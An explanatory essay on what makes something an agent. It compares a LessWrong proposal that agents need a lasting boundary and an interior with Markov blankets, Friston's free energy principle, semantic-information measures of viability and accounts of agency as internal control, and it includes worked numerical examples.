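# What Makes Something an Agent: Lasting Boundaries and an Internal Perspective

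## The question and its terms

An agent, in the loosest sense, is something that acts. A bacterium swimming towards sugar, a cat and a person are examples, and perhaps a firm or a robot is too. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists all use the word but do not share a definition. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviews a series of definitions and finds that most rely on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal", which themselves need defining. For instance, a well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This works well enough for a cat but gives little help with a primitive cell pumping ions out through its membrane, or a bird gliding on the wind. In such cases we need to know where the thing ends and its surroundings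 begin, and what, if anything, goes on inside it.

One proposal is that an agent is something with a lasting boundary and its own states inside that boundary. A commenter called edbs put this most plainly on the discussion forum LessWrong, in a reply to owencb's post *Decomposing Agency* (2024) that compares a cubic metre of rock, a cubic metre of air and a living organism. The rock, edbs writes, has a persistent boundary but no interior states in an informational sense, because anything that puts information into its surface, such as a push or a vibration, carries the same information through to the middle. The air has many interior states but no persistent boundary, since it starts to disperse at once. The organism has both, and is therefore an agent.

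Another reader suspected that this definition would include black holes, and edbs replied by describing the rock in more detail. In this description, the whole rock presses back when pressed lightly, and cutting off a layer exposes more rock. The rock is in this sense all surface, whereas an animal that loses its surface usually dies. Whether real rock and real air behave this way is a question for physics. The comparison also depends on the terms "boundary", "persistent" and "interior", each of which has more than one meaning in the literature.

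### Markov blankets and mutual information

Take a room, its wall and the street outside. On a cold day the street is cold, the wall is cold and the room tends to be cold too, so someone who reads a thermometer in the street learns something about the room. Now suppose that the cold can reach the room only by way of the wall. Someone who already knows the temperature of the wall then learns nothing more about the room by going out into the street. The room and the street are *conditionally independent* given the wall. In symbols, with $r$, $w$ and $s$ for the temperatures of room, wall and street:

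$$p(r, s \mid w) = p(r \mid w)\, p(s \mid w)$$

Opening a window makes the equation false, because street air can then enter the room without passing through the wall. To make it true again, we have to count whatever comes through the window as part of the barrier.

A set of variables that makes an inside and an outside conditionally independent in this way is a *Markov blanket*. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notion to pick out the complete set of variables that bear on an inference about some chosen "internal" ones. In a network of causes and effects, the blanket of a variable contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The other causes are included because knowing an effect makes its causes informative about each other. For example,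 if you know that a lawn is wet, learning that it has not rained tells you something about the sprinkler. Some authors reserve the term "Markov boundary" for the smallest possible blanket. The word "boundary" on its own covers whatever separates a system's inside from its outside, physically (a membrane) or statistically (a Markov blanket).

For edbs, whether something is an agent comes down to how *mutual information* flows between its interior and the exterior. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and its unit is the bit (or the nat, if one uses natural logarithms):

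$$I(R;S) = \sum_{r,s} p(r,s)\, \log_2 \frac{p(r,s)}{p(r)\,p(s)}$$

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. If the variables are independent, the sum is zero.

Suppose the street is cold on half of all days, the wall matches the street on nine days in ten, and the room matches the wall on nine days in ten. Without any reading, uncertainty about the room is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. A reading from the street reduces it to about 0.68 bits, so the room and the street share about 0.32 bits of mutual information. A reading from the wall reduces it to about 0.47 bits, and adding the street reading doesn't reduce it further. Given the wall, the room and the street share no further information, which is the blanket condition.

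The leftover 0.47 bits measure how much the room can still vary once the wall is fixed. If the room matched the wall every day, this figure would be zero, but the wall would still be a Markov blanket, because a quantity that cannot vary is trivially independent of everything else. According to edbs, the rock is in this situation. So a Markov blanket does not guarantee that anything inside it varies in ways the blanket doesn't determine. Anyone who thinks agents need such variation has to add it as a separate requirement.

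### Sensory, active and internal states

Most of the writing on Markov blankets and agency comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators. His free energy principle is the claim that anything with a Markov blanket can be described as inferring what lies outside it. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) splits the blanket into two kinds of states according to the direction of influence.

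Suppose the wall of the room has a doorbell and an outside lamp. People in the street ring the bell, and people in the room hear it but do not ring it. The bell is a *sensory state*: it influences the inside and is influenced by the outside, but not by the inside. The lamp is an *active state*: people in the room switch it on and off, and it lights the street, but nobody in the street can reach the switch. What happens in the room makes up the *internal states*, and what happens in the street makes up the *external states*. The room and the street affect each other in a loop, but only through the bell and the lamp.

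Biological examples follow the same plan. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* treats the contents of a cell as internal states and the fluid around it as external ones, with the receptors on the membrane and the actin filaments of the cell's skeleton in the blanket between them. For a nervous system, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, identify the sensory states with the sense organs and the active states with the parts of the body that move. They also apply the scheme to a gas in a container, where the container is the blanket. (The cubic metre of air that edbs describes has no container, which is why it disperses.)

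This scheme is symmetrical. From the street's side, the lamp is sensory and the bell is active, and the mathematics doesn't determine that the room is the agent and the street its environment. edbs concedes this. The scheme is also very general. According to *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024), any object that one can distinguish from the rest of a system must have a boundary, and mathematically that boundary must be a Markov blanket. If so, rocks have blankets just as bacteria do, and either something else distinguishes bacteria from rocks or rocks are agents to a very slight degree.

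### Two readings of "persistent boundary"

The blanket equation can hold at one moment without continuing to hold, and if it does continue, the reason can vary. In the weak reading, a *persistent boundary* is one that stays in place over the period in question, for whatever reason. A *self-maintained boundary* persists because of what the system itself does.

A rock's surface persists because rock is hard, but a cell has to work to keep its boundary. *Multiscale integration* describes the cell as assembling its boundary out of a molecular soup and then constantly maintaining it so that the cell doesn't dissolve back into the soup. Being active is not enough to sustain a boundary. A lightning bolt is active and self-organising, but as *A tale of two densities* points out, it destroys the difference in electrical charge that gave rise to it.

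A later forum exchange shows how the two readings differ. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock is not an agent, even though its boundaries are reasonably clear and generally outlast those of living things. A reader replied that a hammer blow destroys the rock but only injures a person, because people act on the world to keep their internal states within certain limits. The hammer is a somewhat unfair test, because a light tap leaves the rock intact and a hard enough blow kills the person. It is fairer to compare them undisturbed, since a rock lasts without doing anything, while a cell falls apart if it stops maintaining its membrane.

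Computer programs fall in between. According to edbs, they have a lasting informational boundary in the interfaces through which other software reaches them, but it lasts mostly because humans, rather than the programs themselves, work to protect it. edbs rates programs as agents, though not very good ones.

The original comment changes its test for a boundary. At first, the rock has a persistent boundary because its surface lasts. But when edbs turns to *viability*, or how well a system stays within the range of states in which it continues to exist, the test becomes whether the system can maintain its own boundary against disruption. If this stricter test applied from the start, the rock would not have a boundary either, so it would no longer be an example of a boundary without an interior.

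### Three readings of "internal perspective"

The other half of the proposal, an internal perspective, is even harder to define. In the weakest sense, a system has an *interior* if its internal states can vary while the blanket stays fixed. The room has an interior of 0.47 bits in this sense. The variation doesn't have to be about anything, so random fluctuations are enough.

An *internal model* requires more. The internal states must carry information about the outside, and the system must use them in acting on it. The room shares 0.32 bits with the street, which meets the first condition, and a thermostat that turns on the heating when the room gets cold would meet the second. These conditions are not hard to meet, and some authors require even less. Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguish having a model from being one, and hold that an organism *is* a model of its surroundings. The build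 of a fish, for example, embodies regularities of the water it lives in, whether or not anything in the fish represents the water.

The strongest sense is a *point of view*, meaning that things are good or bad for the system, or that there is something it is like to be it. The philosopher Evan Thompson uses "interiority" in this sense when he writes about living things. According to Charles Siewert's review of Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson thinks that things have significance for a self-maintaining organism once it can adapt flexibly enough, and that this gives it an inwardness that is at least a precursor of the inwardness of consciousness.

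edbs also says "interiority", and means something far thinner. Much of the dispute about agency comes from sliding between the two. Consider a thermos flask of hot tea. The tea swirls about while the flask stays still, so it has an interior. The tea also cools faster on a cold day, so its temperature carries a little information about the weather, but the flask does nothing with that information, and it has no internal model. Nor does it matter to the tea whether it gets cold. Someone who reasons that the flask has interiority, that interiority is the beginning of subjectivity, and that the flask must therefore have a trace of subjectivity has changed the meaning of the word halfway through. Nobody would fall for this with a flask. With a bacterium it is much easier, because there all three senses are at least candidates.

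The comment itself contains a milder version of the slide. edbs argues that a thing can take in and hold information only if it can be in many different states, which a rigid rock cannot. That is a good reason to think that an internal model requires an interior, but not that every interior comes with an internal model. The word "sentience" carries the same risk. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) write of "an elementary form of inference or sentience", though inference and sentience are quite different things in ordinary English.

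### The possible answers

A lasting boundary and an internal perspective could bear on agency in several ways. Both may be necessary, a claim that a single agent lacking one of them would refute. They may be sufficient together, which a single non-agent with both would refute. One may be sufficient alone, in which case the other is either unnecessary or always accompanies it. Or neither may be necessary, because agency consists in something else, such as the pursuit of goals.

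edbs holds that the two features are necessary and jointly sufficient. The rock and the air support rather less than that. If neither is an agent, then a lasting boundary is not enough alone, and an interior is not enough alone. To find out whether every agent has both, one has to look at agents, including odd ones. And the flask of tea, whose walls last and whose contents move, is a reason to doubt that the two together are enough, at least on the weakest reading of each.

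Four positions have formed around these options.

- An agent needs both a persistent boundary and an interior, according to edbs, who adds that an agent can persist only if it can observe its environment and learn about it (a hard rock persists without observing anything, but is no agent).
- A lasting boundary is enough on a view that draws on Friston's work, since, as *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) reports his argument, the states behind a blanket with sensory and active states will appear to infer what lies outside, and action will appear to preserve the blanket.
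- Barandiaran and colleagues ask for more, namely that the system produce and sustain its own identity and regulate its dealings with the environment by norms, a view that Barandiaran (2025) restates in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*.
- One of the two features can be missing, on the view of critics such as a participant in the 2024 discussion who imagined a content-recommendation system that steers hard towards a target without any drive to preserve a boundary.

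## The case that an agent needs both

Comparing a rock, some air and an organism illustrates the claim that an agent needs both a lasting boundary and an interior, but it doesn't explain why. edbs gave a reason later in the same discussion, in an argument about what it takes to survive:

1. The environment varies. It is sometimes warm and sometimes cold, sometimes full of sugar and sometimes full of salt.
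2. An agent can persist in only some of the states it might end up in. Outside them, its matter still exists, but the pattern that made it an agent dissolves into the surroundings.
3. So the agent has to observe its surroundings and act, in order to steer towards the states in which it persists.
4. The environment also keeps changing. Even an agent that started out steering perfectly would be relying on a model that goes out of date, and would then steer wrongly and die. So it has to learn as well.

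The boundary comes in at step 2. A pattern that can dissolve into its surroundings has to stay separate from them, and on edbs's view a Markov blanket separates them. But the argument starts from something that persists and works out what it needs, so it gives no reason to think that everything that acts must also persist. That half of the position rests on cases like the air, where nothing stays together long enough for us to say it acted.

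Steps 3 and 4 support the interior. Observing and acting require sensory and active states, but these belong to the blanket, and a sensor could in principle drive a movement directly. In a mousetrap, pressure on the plate releases the bar, and nothing in between needs to represent the mouse. edbs replies that even a purely reactive system has to act as if it were making inferences, because the delay between receiving an observation and having to act on it varies. If a bacterium detects salt but has to turn a second later, its receptors may by then be responding to something else, so some other part has to store the earlier reading. That part would be an internal model, since it carries information about the outside and the bacterium uses it to act. Learning requires more, because how the bacterium responds to a reading also has to change.

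Something can also last by becoming very hard. edbs accepts that this works but says it gives up agency. A hard rock is fixed in a single pattern that neither the environment nor the rock itself can change. It therefore can't act, because actions are motions and every motion requires at least a little change. This argument supports the need for an interior only in the weakest sense, as room to vary.

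Survival alone doesn't require observation, since rocks survive without it. At most, observation is necessary for things that survive by acting, in surroundings that vary too much for them to withstand passively.

### Agency by degrees

On edbs's account, something is agent-like to the degree that it persists through disruption without help, and only in the contexts where it does so. A goldfish, for example, is more agent-like in a pond than on a carpet. By this standard, edbs rates computer programs low. In a later reply, edbs goes further and says that systems which depend on humans to build and maintain them aren't really agents, but "powerful smart-tools". By contrast, an AI that could improve itself without help would have to be an agent, since it would have a boundary to maintain. A graded account doesn't need this sharp line, because it could place dependent programs near the bottom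 of the scale.

"Without help" is also difficult to apply. A newborn baby soon dies if nobody feeds it, while bacteria in the same room survive on their own, but few people would conclude that the bacteria are more agent-like than the baby. If unaided persistence were all that counted, a block of granite would rank above both. To avoid this result, we should count only the persistence that something owes to information about its surroundings.

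### Survival with and without information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a way to measure this in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They divide the world into a system $X$ and an environment $Y$, and count any correlation between the two as *syntactic information*. A stone that is warm on sunny days has syntactic information about the weather, although it makes no difference to the stone. *Semantic information* is the part that the system needs to keep existing. To find it, they break the correlation and check whether the system lasts less well over a chosen period of time, $\tau$.

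This requires a number for how well something lasts, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call a viability function. They use the negative of the system's entropy at the end of the period:

$$V(p_{X_\tau}) = -S(p_{X_\tau}) = \sum_{x} p(x)\, \log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$ at time $\tau$. Entropy is zero if the system is certain to be in one state, and $n$ bits if it is equally likely to be in any of $2^n$ states. Entropy is useful here because there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about $2^{46,000,000}$. If the probability is spread widely over all these arrangements, the bacterium is almost certainly dead.

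Low entropy is therefore necessary for staying alive but not sufficient, because the few states the system might be in could be ones in which it can't survive. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that the system is still the same thing, since, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. One could instead use the probability that the system is in a viable state, but that requires listing the viable states, which nobody knows how to do even for *E. coli*.

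The next step is to scramble the correlation. One replaces the actual joint distribution of system and environment at the start with the product of their separate distributions:

$$p(x_0, y_0) \;\rightarrow\; p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$$

This leaves the systems and the environments as they were but pairs them at random. One then lets both versions run until time $\tau$ and subtracts. Writing $\hat{p}$ for the scrambled version, the *viability value* of the information is

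$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat{p}_{X_\tau}) = S(\hat{p}_{X_\tau}) - S(p_{X_\tau})$$

For example, suppose an animal's food is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the animal has time to try only one side. It starts with one bit of information, namely which side the food is on. If it eats, it ends up in one definite state on that side. If it doesn't, it dies and could be in any of $2^{100}$ equally likely states.

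With the information intact, the animal always eats. The only uncertainty at the end is which side it is on, so its entropy is 1 bit. After scrambling, it still goes left half the time, and the food is still on the left half the time, but the two no longer go together. The animal therefore dies half the time. Its entropy is now 1 bit for whether it is alive, plus half of 1 bit for which side it is on if it is alive, plus half of 100 bits for its state if it is dead:

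$$S(\hat{p}_{X_\tau}) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100 = 51.5 \text{ bits}$$

The viability value is $51.5 - 1 = 50.5$ bits, so one bit of information about the food makes a very large difference to whether the animal still exists.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert observe that swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble into dust within a year. The two entropies are nearly equal, so the difference is close to zero. A hurricane also scores close to zero over an hour, even though it is far more active than a rock and needs a constant supply of energy. It would carry on much as before if it were moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air. But if a bird has hidden food in a forest, moving it to a random forest makes its memories of where the food is useless, so it is more likely to die.

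The same subtraction applies to the cubic metre of air, though Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't discuss that example. The air disperses whether or not its initial state carries information about its surroundings, so its entropy ends up high either way and the difference is again about zero. The rock also scores zero, but because it doesn't need information to last.

| System | Viability with information intact | Viability after scrambling | Difference |
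|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | High | High | About zero |
| Loose air | Low | Low | About zero |
| Food-hiding bird | High | Lower | Positive |

This is the best reason to think the two requirements belong together. Something scores high only if it lasts and would last less well if its information about its surroundings were wrong.

### Which information counts

The viability value doesn't identify which pieces of information matter. If the animal in the example also had 1,000 bits of irrelevant information about its surroundings, the value would be the same. To separate the useful bit from the rest, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the information, by merging states of the environment so that the system can't tell them apart. They look for the partial scrambling that preserves the least information without reducing viability. The amount of information it preserves is the amount of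 semantic information.

They try this on a simulated agent that lives in a row of five locations. It starts in the middle, knowing exactly where the food is, and eats any food that is at most one location away. If it goes five steps without eating, it dies. Since the food is equally likely to be in any of the five locations, the agent starts with $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32, bits of information. But it can reach food in any of the three middle locations without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These possibilities have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives

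$$-\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\log_2\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}\log_2\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{3}{5}\log_2\tfrac{3}{5}\right) \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

The other 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival. Scrambling everything costs the agent about 22.1 bits of viability.

In another version of the simulation, the agent moves away from where it believes the food to be. It still has 1.37 bits of semantic information, because the information still affects whether it survives, but the viability value is now about −13.7 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system with more semantic information is more of an autonomous agent, but they leave open which measure to use. If the measure is the amount of information, the food-avoider is as much of an agent as the food-seeker, but if it is the viability value, the food-avoider ranks below a rock. Someone who ties agency to persistence, as edbs does,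 should prefer the viability value, though it is strange to deny that an animal is acting just because its actions are disastrous for it.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) ran a more lifelike test in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. Their simulated forager burns fuel as it crosses a plane, and turns towards food when its sensor detects some nearby. They define viability as the forager's expected lifetime. To scramble the information, they add noise to the sensor, so that the forager heads off in slightly or completely the wrong direction. Each detection provides 3 bits of information when the noise can put the heading anywhere within 22.5 degrees of the right one, and none when the heading is completely random.

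The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels. Up to a critical level, noise made little or no difference to how long the forager lived, but beyond that level its lifetime fell sharply. This makes sense because a forager that collects food from a short distance away doesn't need a perfect heading. The result also suggests that one can distinguish useful from useless information in systems more complicated than a row of five locations. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review of this work, proposes applying the measure to a physical experiment in a flow reactor, a vessel with fluid running through it.

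The information in the five-location example is there from the start, like the bird's memories. edbs's argument is about observation, which goes on all the time. For this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second version of the measure that uses *transfer entropy*, the information that the environment's present state provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's own present state already provides:

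$$I(Y_t; X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$$

Scrambling this flow preserves the information the system starts with but stops it from gaining any more. A bacterium that follows a trail of sugar would then do badly, because it has to keep checking which way the sugar lies.

This comes close to edbs's position but doesn't quite reach it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't test for a Markov blanket, and they consider it an advantage not to have to divide a system into a membrane and an interior. They also avoid the question of whether it has an internal model. To score well on their measure, a system needs states that can vary with its surroundings, but those states could all be on its surface. So the measure supports a link between lasting and using information, but it doesn't establish whether the information has to be behind a boundary. It also depends on the scientist's choice of viability function, time period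 and dividing line between system and environment.

In a recent preprint, *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) requires an agent both to persist as an object and to make a difference to the outside world, and tests for each separately. In a small simulated world, a system passes the persistence test if there is a set of safe states it can always remain in by choosing an action it has the resources to take. The other test measures how much information the system's choice of actions can convey to the outside. A system with only one available action scores 0 bits on this test, however stable it is. The simulation shows that a system can have one feature without the other, but it can't show that agents need both, because Tsiokos builds that into the definition. Making a difference to the outside world is also not the same as having an interior.

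### Control from within

Another argument for the interior doesn't depend on survival. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that agency depends on where a thing's guidance comes from. They start with goal-directed behaviour, which they define as getting back on course after a disturbance and being able to find that course from many starting points. A dung beetle walking away from a dung pile does both. Polarised light in the sky guides it, and it gets lost if an experimenter blocks its view of the sky with a small shield. Babcock and McShea call the light a *field*, a larger structure that surrounds and directs a smaller thing.

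On this view, goal-directedness doesn't make something an agent. A rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, since gravity directs it to the bottom, but it has almost no agency because the guidance comes from outside. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried out by a rip current and the other swimming out to get away from noisy children. Both have a direction, but only the second swimmer's movement comes from within, from a desire for quiet that controls the brain's motor centres and through them the muscles. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that one thing controls another when changes in the first reliably show up as changes in the second. A bacterium in this sense controls its flagellum, the tail that propels it, while a rock controls no part of itself.

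This interior needs some parts that direct others, not just states that vary freely, and the more levels of direction it has, the more room there is for agency. That plausibly explains what the rock lacks, even if its atoms turn out to vary a good deal. The argument also requires a boundary, though not a sharp one, because otherwise guidance from inside would be no different from guidance from outside. Babcock and McShea suggest that in some insect colonies, the colony may be the agent for many purposes and each ant mainly a part of it. They don't explain why the boundary would have to last beyond the action itself.

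Babcock and McShea's view also conflicts with the argument from survival in some cases. A bacterium that follows a sugar trail is using information to stay alive, so it should score well on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. For Babcock and McShea, the sugar partly controls the bacterium, which has *more* agency when there is no trail and it swims at random, even though it eventually starves. They accept this result and say that organisms do best with moderate rather than maximum agency. They also grant some agency to hurricanes, because the rotation of the whole storm directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

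The two arguments for requiring an interior support different kinds of interior. In the argument from survival, the interior has to respond to the outside, whereas for Babcock and McShea it has to direct the system's behaviour, and outside influence reduces its control. A defender of the position could combine them by saying that an agent takes information from its surroundings but decides for itself what to do with it. This would fit the sugar-following bacterium and the swimmer escaping the noise, but it would mean rejecting the claim that a bacterium gains agency when it loses the trail.

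### A proof and a test

edbs's argument from survival still needs a proof, as other readers in the discussion pointed out. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't supply one. They show how to find out whether a particular system depends on its information, which leaves open whether some other system could survive without any.

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) prove a much narrower case in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. They consider a device with a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, each of which has two states. The device faces unpredictable challenges that require different responses, and information about them can reach the actuator only through the channel. They prove that the device needs a certain minimum of information to succeed. For instance, if there are two equally likely challenges, a device that responds correctly nine times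 out of ten needs at least 0.53 bits of information about which one it faces. But a signal that passes straight from sensor to actuator is enough for this, so the proof doesn't establish that the device must learn. The information isn't sufficient for success either. LuValle and colleagues construct controllers that have the same information but opposite results, much like the agents that seek and avoid food.

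The position also needs a workable test for an interior. edbs says that flows of mutual information are easy to measure in a computer program, but measuring how much the inside varies when the blanket is fixed doesn't distinguish useful states from random noise. LuValle and colleagues use a more demanding test on a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They mark off a stretch of the row as the system, flip one cell inside it, and let the row run while holding the cells outside to the values they would have had without the flip. Any difference that remains inside must then have stayed there, rather than leaving the system and coming back.

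This tests whether a system can hold on to something internally, but an agent shouldn't always hold on to a disturbance. As LuValle and colleagues point out, an error-correcting mechanism may erase the flip, and this doesn't show that the system lacks agency. A cell that quickly repaired every disturbance could fail the test because it maintained itself so well.

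## The case that a lasting boundary is enough

For edbs, a lasting boundary and an interior are separate requirements, and something can meet one without the other. Friston's early work suggests that anything with a lasting boundary also has an interior. If everything that keeps a Markov blanket for long enough behaves as though its inside held beliefs about its outside, an interior doesn't need to be a separate requirement.

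Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, makes this argument about life in general, claiming that any *ergodic* random system with a Markov blanket will appear to maintain itself actively. In an ergodic system, the share of time spent in each state settles to a fixed value in the long run, so we can treat it as the probability of finding the system in that state. Friston also thinks that blankets are almost inevitable if forces act only over short distances, because things that are far apart then can't affect each other directly, and whatever lies between them forms a blanket. He denies that a candle flame has a blanket, because the pattern of connections that makes up a blanket has to change slowly.

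### From a blanket to beliefs

Let $x$ be the state of a system together with its surroundings. It consists of external states $\psi$, sensory states $s$, active states $a$ and internal states $\lambda$, and it changes according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega$$

Here $f(x)$ is the *flow*, how fast and in what direction the system tends to move from state $x$, and $\omega$ is random noise. The blanket is a restriction on the flow. The flow of the internal and active states can depend on $s$, $a$ and $\lambda$ but not on $\psi$, and the flow of the external and sensory states can depend on $\psi$, $s$ and $a$ but not on $\lambda$.

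Once the system has settled down, its flow is related to the long-run probabilities $p(x)$:

$$f(x) = (\Gamma + R)\,\nabla \ln p(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ln p(x)$ points towards more probable states. $\Gamma$ is the strength of the noise, and $R$ accounts for movement that circulates among equally probable states. The system therefore tends to move towards the states it occupies most often, though not by the shortest route. Friston compares this to walking up a winding mountain path.

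A cup of tea shows how little this involves. Let $x$ be the difference in temperature between the tea and the room, and suppose it shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, so that $f(x) = -x$, while noise of strength $\Gamma$ disturbs it. In the long run, $x$ follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\Gamma$, so $\ln p(x)$ is $-x^2/2\Gamma$ plus a constant. The slope of this is $-x/\Gamma$, and multiplying by $\Gamma$ gives $-x$, the flow we started with. Saying that the tea climbs the slope of $\ln p(x)$ towards its most common temperature is just another way of saying that it cools to room temperature.

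Friston observes that, with a blanket in place, the flow of the internal states doesn't depend on the external states, yet it moves toward higher values of a probability that does depend on them. The internal states behave as if they had information about their position in relation to an outside they can't access directly. Friston explains this by averaging. When the doorbell rings, people in the room can only respond in a way that suits, on average, all the situations in the street in which the bell rings, so their response reflects how likely each situation is.

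Friston then treats each internal state as encoding a belief about the outside, in the form of a probability distribution $q(\psi \mid \lambda)$. This allows him to define the *free energy*, written out here as a sum of two terms:

$$F(s,a,\lambda) = -\ln p(s,a,\lambda) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(\psi \mid \lambda)\,\big\|\,p(\psi \mid s,a,\lambda)\,\big]$$

The first term, the *surprise*, is large when the inside and the blanket are in states they rarely occupy. The second term, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the belief is from the actual probabilities of the external states, given the states of the inside and the blanket. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise, so the free energy is never smaller than the surprise.

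If the wall from the earlier example is the whole blanket, and we leave out the surprise of the room's own state, a cold wall has a surprise of 1 bit because the wall is cold half the time. When the wall is cold, the correct belief is that the street is cold with probability 0.9. If the room encodes this belief, the divergence is zero and the free energy is 1 bit. If it encodes a probability of 0.5 instead, the divergence is about 0.74 bits and the free energy is about 1.74 bits. A better belief can remove the 0.74 bits, but to lower the remaining 1 bit of surprise, the room has to act, for instance by warming the wall so that it is rarely cold.

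According to Friston's lemma, the flow of internal and active states reduces free energy. He infers that the internal states will appear to have correct beliefs about the outside and the active states will appear to keep the system in its usual range. The long-run average of surprise is entropy, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert also use low entropy as a sign that something still exists. If Friston's inferences are sound, anything with a lasting blanket will look as though it perceives its surroundings and acts to survive in them.

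The lemma assumes that the system is ergodic, meaning that it keeps returning to the same states with the same frequencies, so the system's persistence is a premise of the proof. An earlier version of the argument held that systems must minimise free energy because otherwise they couldn't exist. Friston calls this somewhat tautological and reverses it, arguing that whatever exists will appear to minimise free energy. This is still a claim about appearances, and near the end of the paper he writes that the resulting homeostasis is "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests".

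### The primordial soup

Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems to show that blankets and lifelike behaviour can arise without being designed. One can think of each subsystem as a large molecule with a position, a velocity and three chemical states. The chemical states follow the Lorenz equations, which are known for chaotic behaviour, and each subsystem influences the chemistry of others within one unit of distance. Subsystems repel each other strongly at close range. A weaker force draws them together if their chemical states match and pushes them apart if they don't. Friction slows them down, and a further force pulls everything towards the centre. Friston also prevented a randomly chosen third of the subsystems from influencing the chemistry of the rest.

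The outcome depends on the parameters. With some values, the subsystems behave like a gas and only occasionally come close enough to interact. With others, they crowd together at the centre until the repulsion blows them apart, sometimes so violently that the system never settles down and isn't ergodic. With others still, they barely move and form something like a crystal. But for most values, the subsystems fly apart, fall back and jostle each other, and after about 1,000 seconds of simulated time they settle into what Friston calls a restless soup.

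He then looked for a blanket in the soup. Over the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run, he recorded which subsystems came within range of each other at least once, and put the result in a matrix $A$. For any set of subsystems that one calls internal, the matrix

$$B = A + A^{T} + A^{T}A$$

picks out their blanket, with one term each for effects, causes and the other causes of those effects. To choose the internal set, he used $B$ to rank all the subsystems by how strongly they belonged to the most tightly connected cluster, and took the top eight. Since 82 subsystems were external, this leaves 38 in the blanket. The number eight was Friston's choice, and he accepts that a system can have many different blankets.

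The eight internal subsystems formed a small loop. Active subsystems surrounded them and supported the sensory ones, much as a cell's skeleton supports the receptors in its membrane. The internal subsystems were close together, as expected, because the connections depend on distance. More interestingly, the subsystems unable to influence others all ended up at the edge of the soup, and none became internal in any run.

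If the internal states encode beliefs about the outside, they should help predict what happens there. Friston reduced the chemical activity of the internal subsystems over 512 seconds to 32 main patterns and looked for the combination that best matched the movement of each external subsystem. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which breaks any real connection with the inside but keeps the movements otherwise alike. Five of the 82 external subsystems had a better match than any in the reversed analysis. The best match was the external subsystem farthest from the inside.

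Friston puts the probability of getting this result by chance at 0.00052. This treats the 82 subsystems as independent, even though they affect each other's motion. If they were independent, 0.00052 would be the chance of six or more such scores, and the chance of five or more would be about 0.0034. The correlation is probably real, but it involves only a few of the external subsystems. It also isn't prediction in the ordinary sense, because the patterns include internal activity from up to 16 seconds after each movement as well as before it. However, Friston says the internal activity related to the largest movement seemed to begin before the movement did.

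He compares the effect to Christiaan Huygens's finding that pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step through its tiny vibrations. Each clock then carries information about the other, but nobody would say that a clock perceives its neighbour. The information in the soup likewise meets only half of the definition of an internal model, which also requires the system to use the information when it acts.

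Finally, Friston tested whether the structure maintains itself. He "lesioned" the active, sensory or internal subsystems by preventing them from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, and ran the simulation for another 512 seconds. Without a lesion, the arrangement stayed intact. Lesioned active subsystems quickly left the interior, and the sensory ones moved in and disrupted the internal ones. Lesioned sensory subsystems drifted away. Lesioned internal subsystems migrated out through the blanket, and the structure collapsed.

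This is better evidence of a self-maintained boundary than the correlation is of beliefs. The boundary lasts because of what the parts do, including the parts inside it, but that doesn't show that they maintain it by inferring anything. Subsystems attract each other when their chemical states match, and neighbours come to match by influencing each other. Stopping that influence would therefore weaken the attraction, much as cutting the bonds between a crystal's atoms makes the crystal fall apart.

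### The petrified stone

Friston himself raises the problem that, if everything with a Markov blanket appears to perform inference, lifelike behaviour should be nearly everywhere. An animal's blanket encloses the blankets of its organs, which enclose those of their cells, and the universe probably contains uncountably many more. He guesses that the blankets of living things may be special in having low entropy, because an organism's surface changes slowly compared with what lies on either side of it.

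But he sees that this can't be the whole answer, because living things act on their environment, "unlike a petrified stone with low entropy". He suggests that an organism has to keep moving among its states while returning to a limited number of them, whereas a stone never leaves its usual states. He thinks the circulating part of the flow, $R$, may distinguish the two, but admits he has largely ignored it.

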